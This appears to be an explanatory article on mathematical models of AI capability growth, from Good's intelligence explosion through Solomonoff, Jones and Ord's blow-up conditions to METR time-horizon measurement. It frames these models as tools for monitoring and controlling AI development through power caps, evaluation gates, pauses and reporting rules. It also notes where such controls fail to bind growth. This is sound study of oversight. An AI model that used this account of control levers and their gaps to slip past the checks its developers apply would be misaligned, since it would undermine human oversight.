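# Mathematical models of AI capability growth as a basis for monitoring and controlling AI development

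## What a capability growth model is and which decisions it could support

A capability growth model is an equation, or a set of equations, that gives how fast the capability of AI systems changes, given its current level and inputs such as computing power and research labour. Economists use similar equations to model productivity, and biologists use them to model populations. If such a model describes how fast AI systems improve, up to and beyond human level, developers and regulators could use it to decide when to test a system and when to slow or stop its training.

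Researchers disagree about whether measurements can rule out a runaway, meaning growth that would pass every finite level before some finite date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes statistical tests on quantities that data-centre operators already log, such as electrical power, bandwidth and benchmark scores, and claims that these tests can certify that no runaway is under way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation.

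The question is practical in 2026 because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. In *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that enters the company's production codebase, though this figure doesn't measure its share of research progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher, and Fortune (2026) reports a target date of March 2028. OpenAI adds that people everywhere "need to understand the likely future trajectory of frontier AI", which is in effect a request for a forecast. Scientific American reports that Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing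 frontier development, but that option is of little use without a way to tell when to take it.

### Capability, superintelligence and the feedback idea

Capability means what an AI system can do on a stated set of tasks, under stated conditions of use. A system that repairs a software fault when it can run the code and read the error messages may fail when it has to answer in one go, so whether it "can" repair the fault depends on the conditions. A growth equation also needs a capability measure, which is a rule that turns performance on the tasks into a single number. A. Jafari and colleagues require, among other things, that this number never fall when performance on the tasks improves. Many rules meet that requirement, and the choice among them can change the shape of the growth curve.

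A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all intellectual domains. Nobody has measured such a system, so any growth model's prediction about one is an extrapolation, however well the model fits existing systems.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea that gains in machine capability could lead to further gains to a 1959 text by the statistician Irving John Good, with Alan Turing's 1951 remarks on machines outstripping human powers as a forerunner. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the idea. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and Good concluded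 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Ord makes explicit that the process repeats, which this argument only implies. The first system designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before it. Good did write that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

Good's argument contains no quantities. It gives a reason to expect a better machine after the first one, but doesn't specify how much better it will be or how long the design will take. Improvements might also become harder to find faster than the designers become better at finding them. Suppose the first redesign raises capability by 10% and each later one achieves half the percentage gain of the one before. Capability then levels off about 21% above its starting point, however many redesigns follow, so Good's loop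 keeps running without causing an explosion. A growth model has to supply the missing numbers, and the form of its feedback equation determines what growth they produce.

Recursive self-improvement is the current term for AI systems contributing to the research that produces more capable AI systems. Writers use it in a broad and a narrow sense. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and writes of that stage, "We are not there yet". In Ord's sense, the process has already begun, since AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and help to write the code of new AI systems. The broad sense suits a growth model better because partial help already changes the growth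 rate. A model in which the feedback began only at full autonomy would miss these earlier changes.

### Level, inputs and levers

Jafari and colleagues keep apart three things that loose talk about "AI progress" tends to run together. With A for capability (they write I), their basic equation is

dA/dt = F(A, x, u)

The left side is the rate at which capability changes. On the right, A is the present level of capability, and x stands for the inputs, which are computing power, data, energy and capital. The last term, u, stands for the levers, which are whatever someone can deliberately set. The levers listed include a cap on electrical power, a throttle on computing jobs, a cap on incoming data and an evaluation gate (a test that must be passed before work continues). They also include ordinary training settings, such as how many examples the system processes at a time.

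A quantity is a lever only for those who can control it. Computing power is a lever for the company that owns the machines, but a regulator with no authority over data centres can only monitor it as an input.

Monitoring means using observable signals to estimate the current level of capability and how fast it is changing. Control means setting levers to keep growth within a chosen bound. The framework of Jafari and colleagues includes both. It takes in readings of facility power, temperature, memory bandwidth, sustained computation and benchmark results, and it acts through the levers just listed.

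Successful monitoring does not guarantee control. A warning may come too late for an intervention to take effect, or the growth may come from a source that the intervention does not affect. For example, a power cap limits how much computation a facility can run, but it does not stop researchers from finding an algorithm that gets more out of the same computation. The guarantee that Jafari and colleagues attach to power caps applies only if capability does not feed back into its own growth much more than proportionally. Some control is also possible without monitoring. A government could cap the power of every data centre without measuring capability, but it would risk setting the cap far too low or far too high.

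Restrictions differ in how much measurement they need. Ord lists several restrictions that laws or company policies might impose on recursive self-improvement, including a limit on how much capability can increase per month, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain approaches. The monthly limit is the most demanding of these because it requires a measure precise enough to show a month's change. An enforced pause requires measuring the capability level but not how fast it is rising. An inspector can enforce a ban on an approach without a growth model, but needs to know which methods a developer is using.

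### Exponential growth and the S-curve

The simplest growth equation sets the rate of change in proportion to the present level:

dA/dt = kA

Its solution is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. The doubling time is constant at ln 2 / k, or about 0.693/k. With k = 0.693 per year, capability doubles every year.

Most real processes that start this way run into some limit. To represent one, Ord subtracts a term that is tiny at first and comes to dominate later:

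dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling of this logistic curve, or S-curve. While A is small compared with K, the second term has little effect and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when A reaches half of K, then slows as A approaches K. The series below uses invented numbers, with a starting level of 1, an initial doubling time of one year and, for the S-curve, a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
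|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 |

At year 3 the two curves are less than 7% apart. If the capability measure is uncertain by 10%, an observer cannot yet tell which curve the system is on, although by year 7 one curve is more than twice as high as the other. Better statistics on the first three years would help only a little, because the curves have hardly diverged by then.

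One early sign that growth is not exponential is a change in the doubling time. The doubling time between any two measurements is the time between them divided by the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. On the S-curve, it is almost exactly one year at the start, about 1.2 years between years 4 and 5, and 1.9 years between years 6 and 7. A lengthening doubling time suggests a ceiling and a shortening one suggests growth faster than exponential, but neither is conclusive because a noisy measure will produce both by chance.

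### Extending a trend and modelling its causes

A forecaster with the first four rows of the table could fit an exponential to them and use it to predict year 5. This method, called trend extrapolation, needs few assumptions and little data, and it works as long as whatever produced the trend continues at the same pace.

A causal model represents what produces the trend. In one form that Jafari and colleagues use, the gain in capability is roughly proportional to C^α D^β η^γ, where C is computing power, D is data and η is the efficiency of the algorithms. Each exponent sets how strongly the gain depends on that factor. If α were 0.5, halving the computing power would cut the gain by about 29%, other things equal. The fitted exponential has no term for computing power, so nobody can use it to work out the effect of halving it. Anyone considering a slowdown needs to know that effect, because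 a slowdown would change causes such as computing power.

Each exponent in a causal model has to be estimated, and each estimate adds error. If the estimates are bad, the model can easily forecast worse than a straight line fitted to the data, at least while conditions stay the same.

The conditions behind past growth may change, most obviously because AI could automate research. Ord considers a case in which AI labour speeds up research tenfold and changes nothing else, so capability follows A(10t) instead of A(t). A doubling time of one year would shrink to about five weeks, and each calendar year would bring a decade of progress at the old human pace. Data from before the speed-up would not show it. Ord uses the example to argue that such a change would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion even though the curve keeps its basic shape.

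### Four decisions and the error each allows

A growth model supports a decision only if the model's error is smaller than the decision's margin, which is how far off the forecast could be before a different choice would have been right. The same forecast may therefore be good enough for one decision but useless for another. This matters for AI because, as Ord notes, feedback loops behave very differently on either side of certain borderlines, and measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy. It will therefore be extremely hard to determine what happens next for a system near a borderline.

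Deciding when to test next tolerates more error in the model than any other decision the model might inform. Suppose a developer wants to retest whenever capability has risen by half. If capability doubles every year, that means testing every seven months. If it actually doubles every nine months, it will have risen by about 70% by the time of the test. The developer can easily allow for this error by testing every four months, which doesn't require knowing the exact doubling time.

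Safeguards take longer to build. A capability threshold is a level at which a developer or a law requires a stated safeguard or a halt, and the lead time is the time between a warning and the arrival of the capability. If the threshold is 32 and the present is year 3, the exponential in the table puts arrival at year 5, a lead time of two years. Suppose this forecast could be wrong by six months either way, which is roughly the difference between the two curves at that level. If the safeguard takes a year to build, work has to begin by year 4 on the central forecast, and a developer that starts promptly will finish in time even if the capability arrives six months early. If the safeguard takes 21 months, work has to begin within three months on the central forecast, and an arrival six months early would mean it is already too late, so the developer can't tell whether there is still time.

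A decision to slow or stop a training run can depend on a difference that the data do not show. If the threshold in the example is moved to 128, the exponential reaches it in year 7 and the S-curve never does. In year 3 nobody can tell the curves apart, so a developer who stops the run may be giving up a valuable system unnecessarily, and one who continues may be four years from a level it has no safeguard for. Jafari and colleagues want operators to certify safety when the test comes out safe, escalate when margins shrink, and shut down automatically once the system crosses a threshold. This requires the test to put growth on the right side of a borderline, which is the judgement Ord considers hardest.

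Regulators also have to decide what developers must report. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, the time one round of the feedback loop takes from one improved system to the next. He would ask especially for the generation times of pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, and of later training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Jafari and colleagues' tests would require logs of power, bandwidth, dataset size and benchmark losses. A growth model can help with this decision even when its forecasts are poor, because it identifies the quantities that would matter if growth did speed up. Reporting an unneeded item takes some staff time, but a generation time that no one recorded in 2026 may be impossible to reconstruct later.

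## Which growth equation to use

In the exponential equation, doubling capability always doubles the rate at which it improves. If AI systems do research, the feedback from capability to its rate of improvement could be stronger or weaker than this. The choice of equation matters because slightly stronger feedback can turn exponential growth into a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Doublings that get shorter

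The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff developed one of the earliest models with stronger feedback in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Once AI systems take over the research, each doubling of speed makes them work twice as fast, because they run on the computers they improve, and this halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

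In Solomonoff's own version the date depends on money. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting the human community as 1 and adding artificial researchers to it. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys and R for yearly spending on artificial researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Spending adds researchers, who increase the computing power that each later dollar buys. Solomonoff chose a = 0.173 so that a community of size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, roughly the pace of his time. The two equations combine into dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, in which the community size c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive spending rate R. With R = 1, which is enough to match the human community within a year at starting prices, he calculated that this would take 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years,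 and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving the equation again gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Cutting spending by 99% therefore delays the infinity by about 17 years.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that date. He thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in the 11 years before it. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Proponents claim that such a curve fits a long stretch of growth better than an exponential, and that could be true even if the end of the curve is wrong.

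The earlier assumption that doubling research labour always doubles progress is more doubtful. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power that Solomonoff relied on, has taken more and more labour and capital.

### Effort, resistance and reinvestment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more general equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restates it:

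rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved. Their ratio determines a growth curve only once someone specifies how each depends on capability. Suppose the system contributes effort in proportion to its own capability, while human researchers add a fixed amount. With constant recalcitrance, capability then grows exponentially. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance also rises linearly with capability, the two effects cancel in the long run and capability grows only linearly. If recalcitrance instead fell in inverse proportion to capability, the growth rate would rise with the square of capability, and capability would reach infinity in finite time, as in Solomonoff's model.

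Bostrom's ratio is compatible with almost any forecast. Nobody can test it as it stands because, as Benthall complains, Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or resistance.

Bostrom argued that recalcitrance is probably low for machines. Some of his reasons concern gains that a project can make only once. For example, a human-level system that reads very fast could absorb the internet, and a project that runs on little hardware could buy more. In *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online reading group discussion of his book, one commenter replied that developers would probably have used up such gains on the way to human level. That objection looks stronger now that developers train language models on much of the public internet, using very large amounts of hardware.

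In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much further improvement a system gets from reinvesting an improvement in itself. He compares this to the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. He sets out an argument for each of three positions on AI.

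In the "intelligence fizzle", the factor is well below 1. The argument is that, for most interesting problems, each equal step in performance requires a multiple of the computing power used for the last one, so work w returns only log(w). A million units of work return about 13.8 units. Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the return by only about 0.00001, so the process effectively stops.

In an "intelligence combustion", a view that Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, the factor is just above 1. The world economy is full of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially. AI would shift it to a faster exponential, with a doubling time that Hanson put between a month and a year. At the fast end of that range, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

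Yudkowsky himself defends the "intelligence explosion" position, in which the factor is far above 1. He argues that evolution did not need exponentially more selection to get from earlier hominids to modern humans, and that humans have never been able to reinvest a discovery in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI system could.

These arguments are informal, and Yudkowsky asks for someone to turn each into a return curve that the historical record could refute. His factor also differs from the strength of feedback in Solomonoff's model. A constant factor of 1.5 gives exponential growth if every round takes equally long, and leads to infinity in finite time only if the rounds get shorter.

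### The feedback exponent

A single number can stand for the strength of the feedback if capability enters the equation as a power:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here p is the feedback exponent, which Ord writes r. At p = 2, doubling capability quadruples the rate of improvement, while at p = 0.5 it raises the rate by only 41%. For any p other than 1, integrating gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

When p is below 1, the right-hand side rises steadily and A grows roughly as a power of time, t^(1/(1−p)). That is a straight line at p = 0 and a quadratic curve at p = 0.5. At p = 1 the formula breaks down and the solution is the familiar exponential. When p is above 1, the factor (1 − p) is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks and reaches zero at

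t* = 1 / ((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1))

A now has a negative exponent on the left-hand side, so that side can approach zero only if A grows without bound. Ord calls this runaway growth "singular growth", and in this case the curve is a hyperbola.

Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| p | Shape of growth | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Reaches infinity |
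|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 24 months | 192 months | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 17 months | 48 months | never |
| 1 | exponential | 12 months | 12 months | never |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 11.2 months | 9.1 months | after 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 8.5 months | 3 months | after 3.4 years |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 6 months | 0.75 months | after 2 years |

The last row uses Solomonoff's series of shrinking doubling times, but with a first doubling of one year instead of two. At p = 1.1, by contrast, four years or more of data would show only a mild speed-up, although the curve also reaches infinity in finite time.

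Some historical evidence favours an exponent above 1 when the thing that grows also does the inventing. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population over the last million years was roughly proportional to its size, which means p = 2. The parallel with AI is loose, since people need about two decades to grow up, but the finding shows that exponents above 1 can occur in practice.

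### Jones's research equation with AI researchers

The power law contains no explanation of p. A standard equation from the economics of research supplies one. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for effort lost when researchers working at the same time repeat one another's work and need coordinating. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers increases progress by only 41%. The exponent β, above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. At β = 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced.

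If the number of researchers stays fixed, the feedback exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by arguing that better technology had allowed the population, and with it the supply of researchers, to grow exponentially.

AI changes this because computing power can supply the labour. Ord discusses a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI does research as well as humans do and A measures its computational efficiency, meaning how much research labour a unit of computing power yields. If C is the computing power devoted to research, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

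dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, this is the power law again, with p = 1 + λ − β. An efficiency gain adds researchers, which raises p by λ, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which lowers p by β. Growth is singular when λ is greater than β. With invented values of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, p is 1.2. If β is 0.8 instead, p is 0.7 and efficiency grows only as a power of time.

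Whether λ is smaller or larger than β also determines what a limit on computing power can achieve. If λ is smaller, efficiency can still grow exponentially as long as computing power does, and freezing computing power ends that exponential growth. If λ is larger, freezing computing power delays growth to infinity but doesn't prevent it.

The rule that λ cannot exceed 1 comes from the study of human researchers, and it may not hold for machines. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do far more than n times as much science. Human scientists can share only what they can put into words, but the parts of a large machine could share everything in full detail. If he was right, λ would be above 1, and the difficulty of finding new ideas would have to rise very quickly to prevent an explosion.

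A second difficulty is that L = CA counts only AI labour. As long as humans still do part of the research, efficiency gains add less than the formula implies. Ord notes that a mixture of human and AI labour can be modelled, but that doing so is slightly more complicated.

The derivation also models growth in efficiency rather than intelligence. In this model, the number of AI systems doing research grows explosively, but each is about as intelligent as the first, so Ord calls it a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

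### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Under the power law, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a by-product of using a power. He starts from the general form dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. To climb a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date of infinity:

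t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level of A to infinity is finite, growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. With f(A) = A² and a start at 2, the integral is ½, so A reaches infinity after half a unit of time. With f(A) = A, growth is exponential and the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

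The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two. It outgrows every multiple of A, so capability eventually overtakes every exponential. But capability stays finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which has no upper limit. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^t). If capability starts at 2 (using natural logarithms), it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four. Each further doubling from that start takes less time, roughly 1/n for the nth, but the total time still grows without limit because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite sum, unlike Solomonoff's series of halvings.

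Ord concedes that this zone is narrow. Raising the logarithm to a power even slightly above 1 makes growth reach infinity in finite time again, and a little duplicated effort could slow growth to below exponential. He gives a mechanism that would produce A log A, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many colleagues it has. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also preferred this form, because he could not see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

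Growth from 168 to 1.1 million in one unit of time is about as bad as infinite growth for someone who has to prepare safeguards. The result matters more as a warning that proving growth is faster than exponential does not prove that it will become infinite in finite time.

### Rounds that take time

All the equations so far treat feedback as continuous, so each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers must train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. The length of one such round, called the generation time, can be decades for a successor to the lithography that prints advanced chips, months for a better pre-training process, or seconds for a change to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions.

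Counted in rounds, growth follows

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 2, the stepwise equation gives levels of 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first four rounds. The continuous equation with the same f and starting level reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If each round takes one unit, the stepwise level stays finite at every date, because the system has made only a finite number of finite gains by then.

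Ord then lets the length of the rounds vary, with T(n) as the duration of the nth. His theorem is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains add up to infinity.

Capability passes every level by a finite date if infinitely many rounds of improvement take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. Both conditions are necessary. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the total gain is bounded, capability stays below some ceiling however many rounds there are.

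Growth is singular, meaning that capability becomes infinite in finite time, only if capability increases without limit over successive rounds and the round lengths have a finite sum. Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If each round multiplies capability by 2^A, an absurdly fast rate, but round lengths shrink as 1/n, the lengths have no finite sum and capability stays finite at any finite time. If each round adds only 1/n to capability but round lengths shrink as 1/n^1.01, the lengths add up to about 100 times the first, and capability is infinite at the end of that time. Singular growth therefore depends almost entirely on how fast the rounds shorten.

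Yudkowsky's nuclear example shows how much the length of a round matters, even for ordinary exponential growth. The first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, ran at a multiplication factor of 1.0006, so its output doubled about every 1,155 rounds. About 0.6% of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, when fission products decayed, and this stretched the average round to about a tenth of a second. Output therefore doubled every two minutes, which gave the operators time to shut the reactor down. With the same factor from immediate neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

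Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which also depends on how much each round adds. If every round takes six months but multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero, but capability does not become infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless the rest changes too. For instance, an agent that keeps rewriting its own harness still uses the same model.

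If doubling times in Solomonoff's example have a floor of three months, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3, … months. The table counts completed doublings and adds a floor of one month for comparison.

| Month | No floor | Floor of 3 months | Floor of 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 60 | – | 512 | 262,144 |
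| 72 | – | 8,192 | about 1.1 billion |

At month 48, capability is 32 times the starting level rather than infinite. After that it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. The columns agree for 45 months and then differ by enormous factors, so a forecaster cannot infer the minimum round length from the curve in advance. The people who run the training would have to estimate it.

Ord expects an explosion to go through similar phases. Growth starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the generation time, then settles into a much faster exponential once the generation time stops falling. Finally it levels off.

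For monitoring, a model with explicit rounds and a minimum round length is a better default than a power law alone. It never produces an infinity, and developers can record how long each round took. But the theorem covers only one loop at a time, and a developer may change the harness weekly and pre-train a new model twice a year, so someone has to judge which loop determines the growth rate.

### Ceilings and rising resistance

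None of the equations with a positive feedback term levels off by itself. This holds even for Jones's equation with a large β, where ideas keep getting harder to find but never run out. Anyone who fits that equation has therefore ruled out a plateau before looking at the data. Ord adds one as in the S-curve, by subtracting a second term:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

Growth stops at the level A* where g(A) equals f(A). He lists several things that could set this level. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. The best possible silicon chips and neural networks may fall well short of what physics allows. Training data lack much of what people know but never write down. A system's growing complexity could also stall its improvement long before it reaches any of these limits, so two intelligence explosions could end at different levels.

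Some ceiling certainly exists, but that gives little reassurance unless someone can say where it is. In the example with a three-month floor, a ceiling somewhat above 32 would begin to slow growth before month 48, while a ceiling of a million would make almost no difference until well into the eighth year.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), part of a literature that collects such objections, lists bottlenecks in computing and knowledge, limits on what self-improvement can do, and doubts about the assumed growth rates.

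Benthall tries to show where the resistance would come from. He argues that a system can't become more intelligent in any field without predicting better, and he models prediction as Bayesian inference, in which an agent starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data. Such an agent could improve in four ways. It could calculate its updates more accurately, until they were exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, but the only intelligent way to choose them is to learn from data. Or it could get better data, which means interacting with the world.

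Benthall concludes that a system could not achieve an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own algorithms, and that further progress would depend on hardware and data. If both become harder to obtain, recalcitrance rises with intelligence and growth stays slow. He calls this "not a decisive" argument.

Benthall's argument is strongest against a sealed-off program that rewrites itself on a fixed computer. AI developers, however, keep buying hardware and collecting data for their systems. Improvement becomes impossible only at Benthall's limits on accuracy and speed, and he doesn't estimate how far existing systems are from them. A system that wastes 99.9% of its computation could become a thousand times more efficient before reaching the limit. His argument is therefore a good reason to include g(A) in the equation, but it doesn't give the level at which g(A) dominates.

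### What adoption data can show

Narain, Swami, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution and control of artificial superintelligence (ASI)*, instead use data to argue for slow growth. They fit technology-diffusion curves to robotics, telecommunications and solar energy, which they treat as possible forerunners of superintelligence. The curves fit well and rise gradually. From this they infer that superintelligence would also arrive gradually and that there appears to be no threat of an "existential catastrophe".

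A diffusion curve describes how a technology spreads among its possible users. Early buyers influence later ones, so adoption speeds up, then slows when few potential buyers are left. The S-shape comes from the finite number of buyers, not from any limit on how good the product could become. Mobile phones, for example, kept improving long after almost everyone in rich countries had one.

Earlier technologies such as solar panels and telephones also lack the feedback loop at issue, because they do not help design their successors. If AI research comes to rely on AI labour, data from those technologies cannot show what effect the loop has, however well the curves fit. Another reason not to infer safety from gradual adoption is that a developer could use a powerful system for its own research before selling it to anyone. The system would then have almost no adopters while it did the work that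 matters most.

Adoption data are still useful as evidence about inputs. Customers' payments help fund computing power (C in the equation with AI researchers), so a nearly saturated market could slow the growth of C. A forecaster could use a diffusion curve to project the customer-funded part of C, but would still need λ and β to get from computing power to capability.

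## What to measure as capability

To fit any of these growth equations, a forecaster needs a value of A for each AI system in the series. The usual ways of assigning these values can lead to different conclusions about whether growth is speeding up, even when applied to the same systems and test results.

### From a ranking to a number

Even ranking the systems requires contestable decisions. AI researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and score each system by the share it solves. If one system writes better code and another translates better, their ranking depends on how much each skill counts. Ord also cites the researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that view, a system that needed a thousand times as much training data as another to reach the same score is less intelligent,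 but the score alone doesn't show the difference.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the gap between the first and second systems is larger than the gap between the second and third. A growth equation needs this information because it describes the size of each gain. Ord uses chess to illustrate the problem. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, and the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 rating points means odds of 10 to 1.

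Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points a year. If its odds against a fixed opponent start at 1 to 1, they rise to 1.8, 3.2, 5.6 and 10 to 1 over the next four years. Progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds, so the feedback exponent p is 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second. No fact about chess makes either scale the right one. Ord complains that papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when the contrast may come from the choice of scale.

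### Time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, borrows its unit from outside AI: the time a task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from software engineering and machine-learning research. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts became the task's length, t. The team then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

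P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Those values put β at about 1, so the curve implies a success rate of about 20% on four-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks. A system can complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail at some shorter ones. Across the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. They had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

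The time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would, so a horizon in hours means hours for a competent newcomer. The tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program has to be able to score the result. On messier tasks, which had more features of real projects such as a changing environment or limited resources, the systems did worse than task length alone predicted, though they improved at a similar pace.

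Some errors affect every system alike. If the task set contains unusually hard ten-minute tasks, every horizon estimate will be too low, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single estimate. In January, METR (2026) adopted a new task set, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems it had measured. The new estimates generally fell within the old uncertainty intervals.

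Multiplying the horizon by ten doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 systems on the 228 tasks of the newer set. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in this set is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 4-minute one, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

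Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on families of tasks that they had left out of the fit, and it predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their scoring measures. Most of the improvement came from older systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The correction therefore barely changes the values for current systems, but it weakens the assumption that equal steps on METR's chart are equal steps in capability. The human times are also less reliable than they look, since 29% are expert estimates that METR used when it could not get enough valid human attempts.

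The current task set also has few very long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements in this range unstable. A horizon is easiest to estimate from many tasks that the system completes about half the time, and there are hardly any such tasks for the strongest systems. For Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the result was a lower bound, "at least 16 hours". As of October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian describe the chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version.

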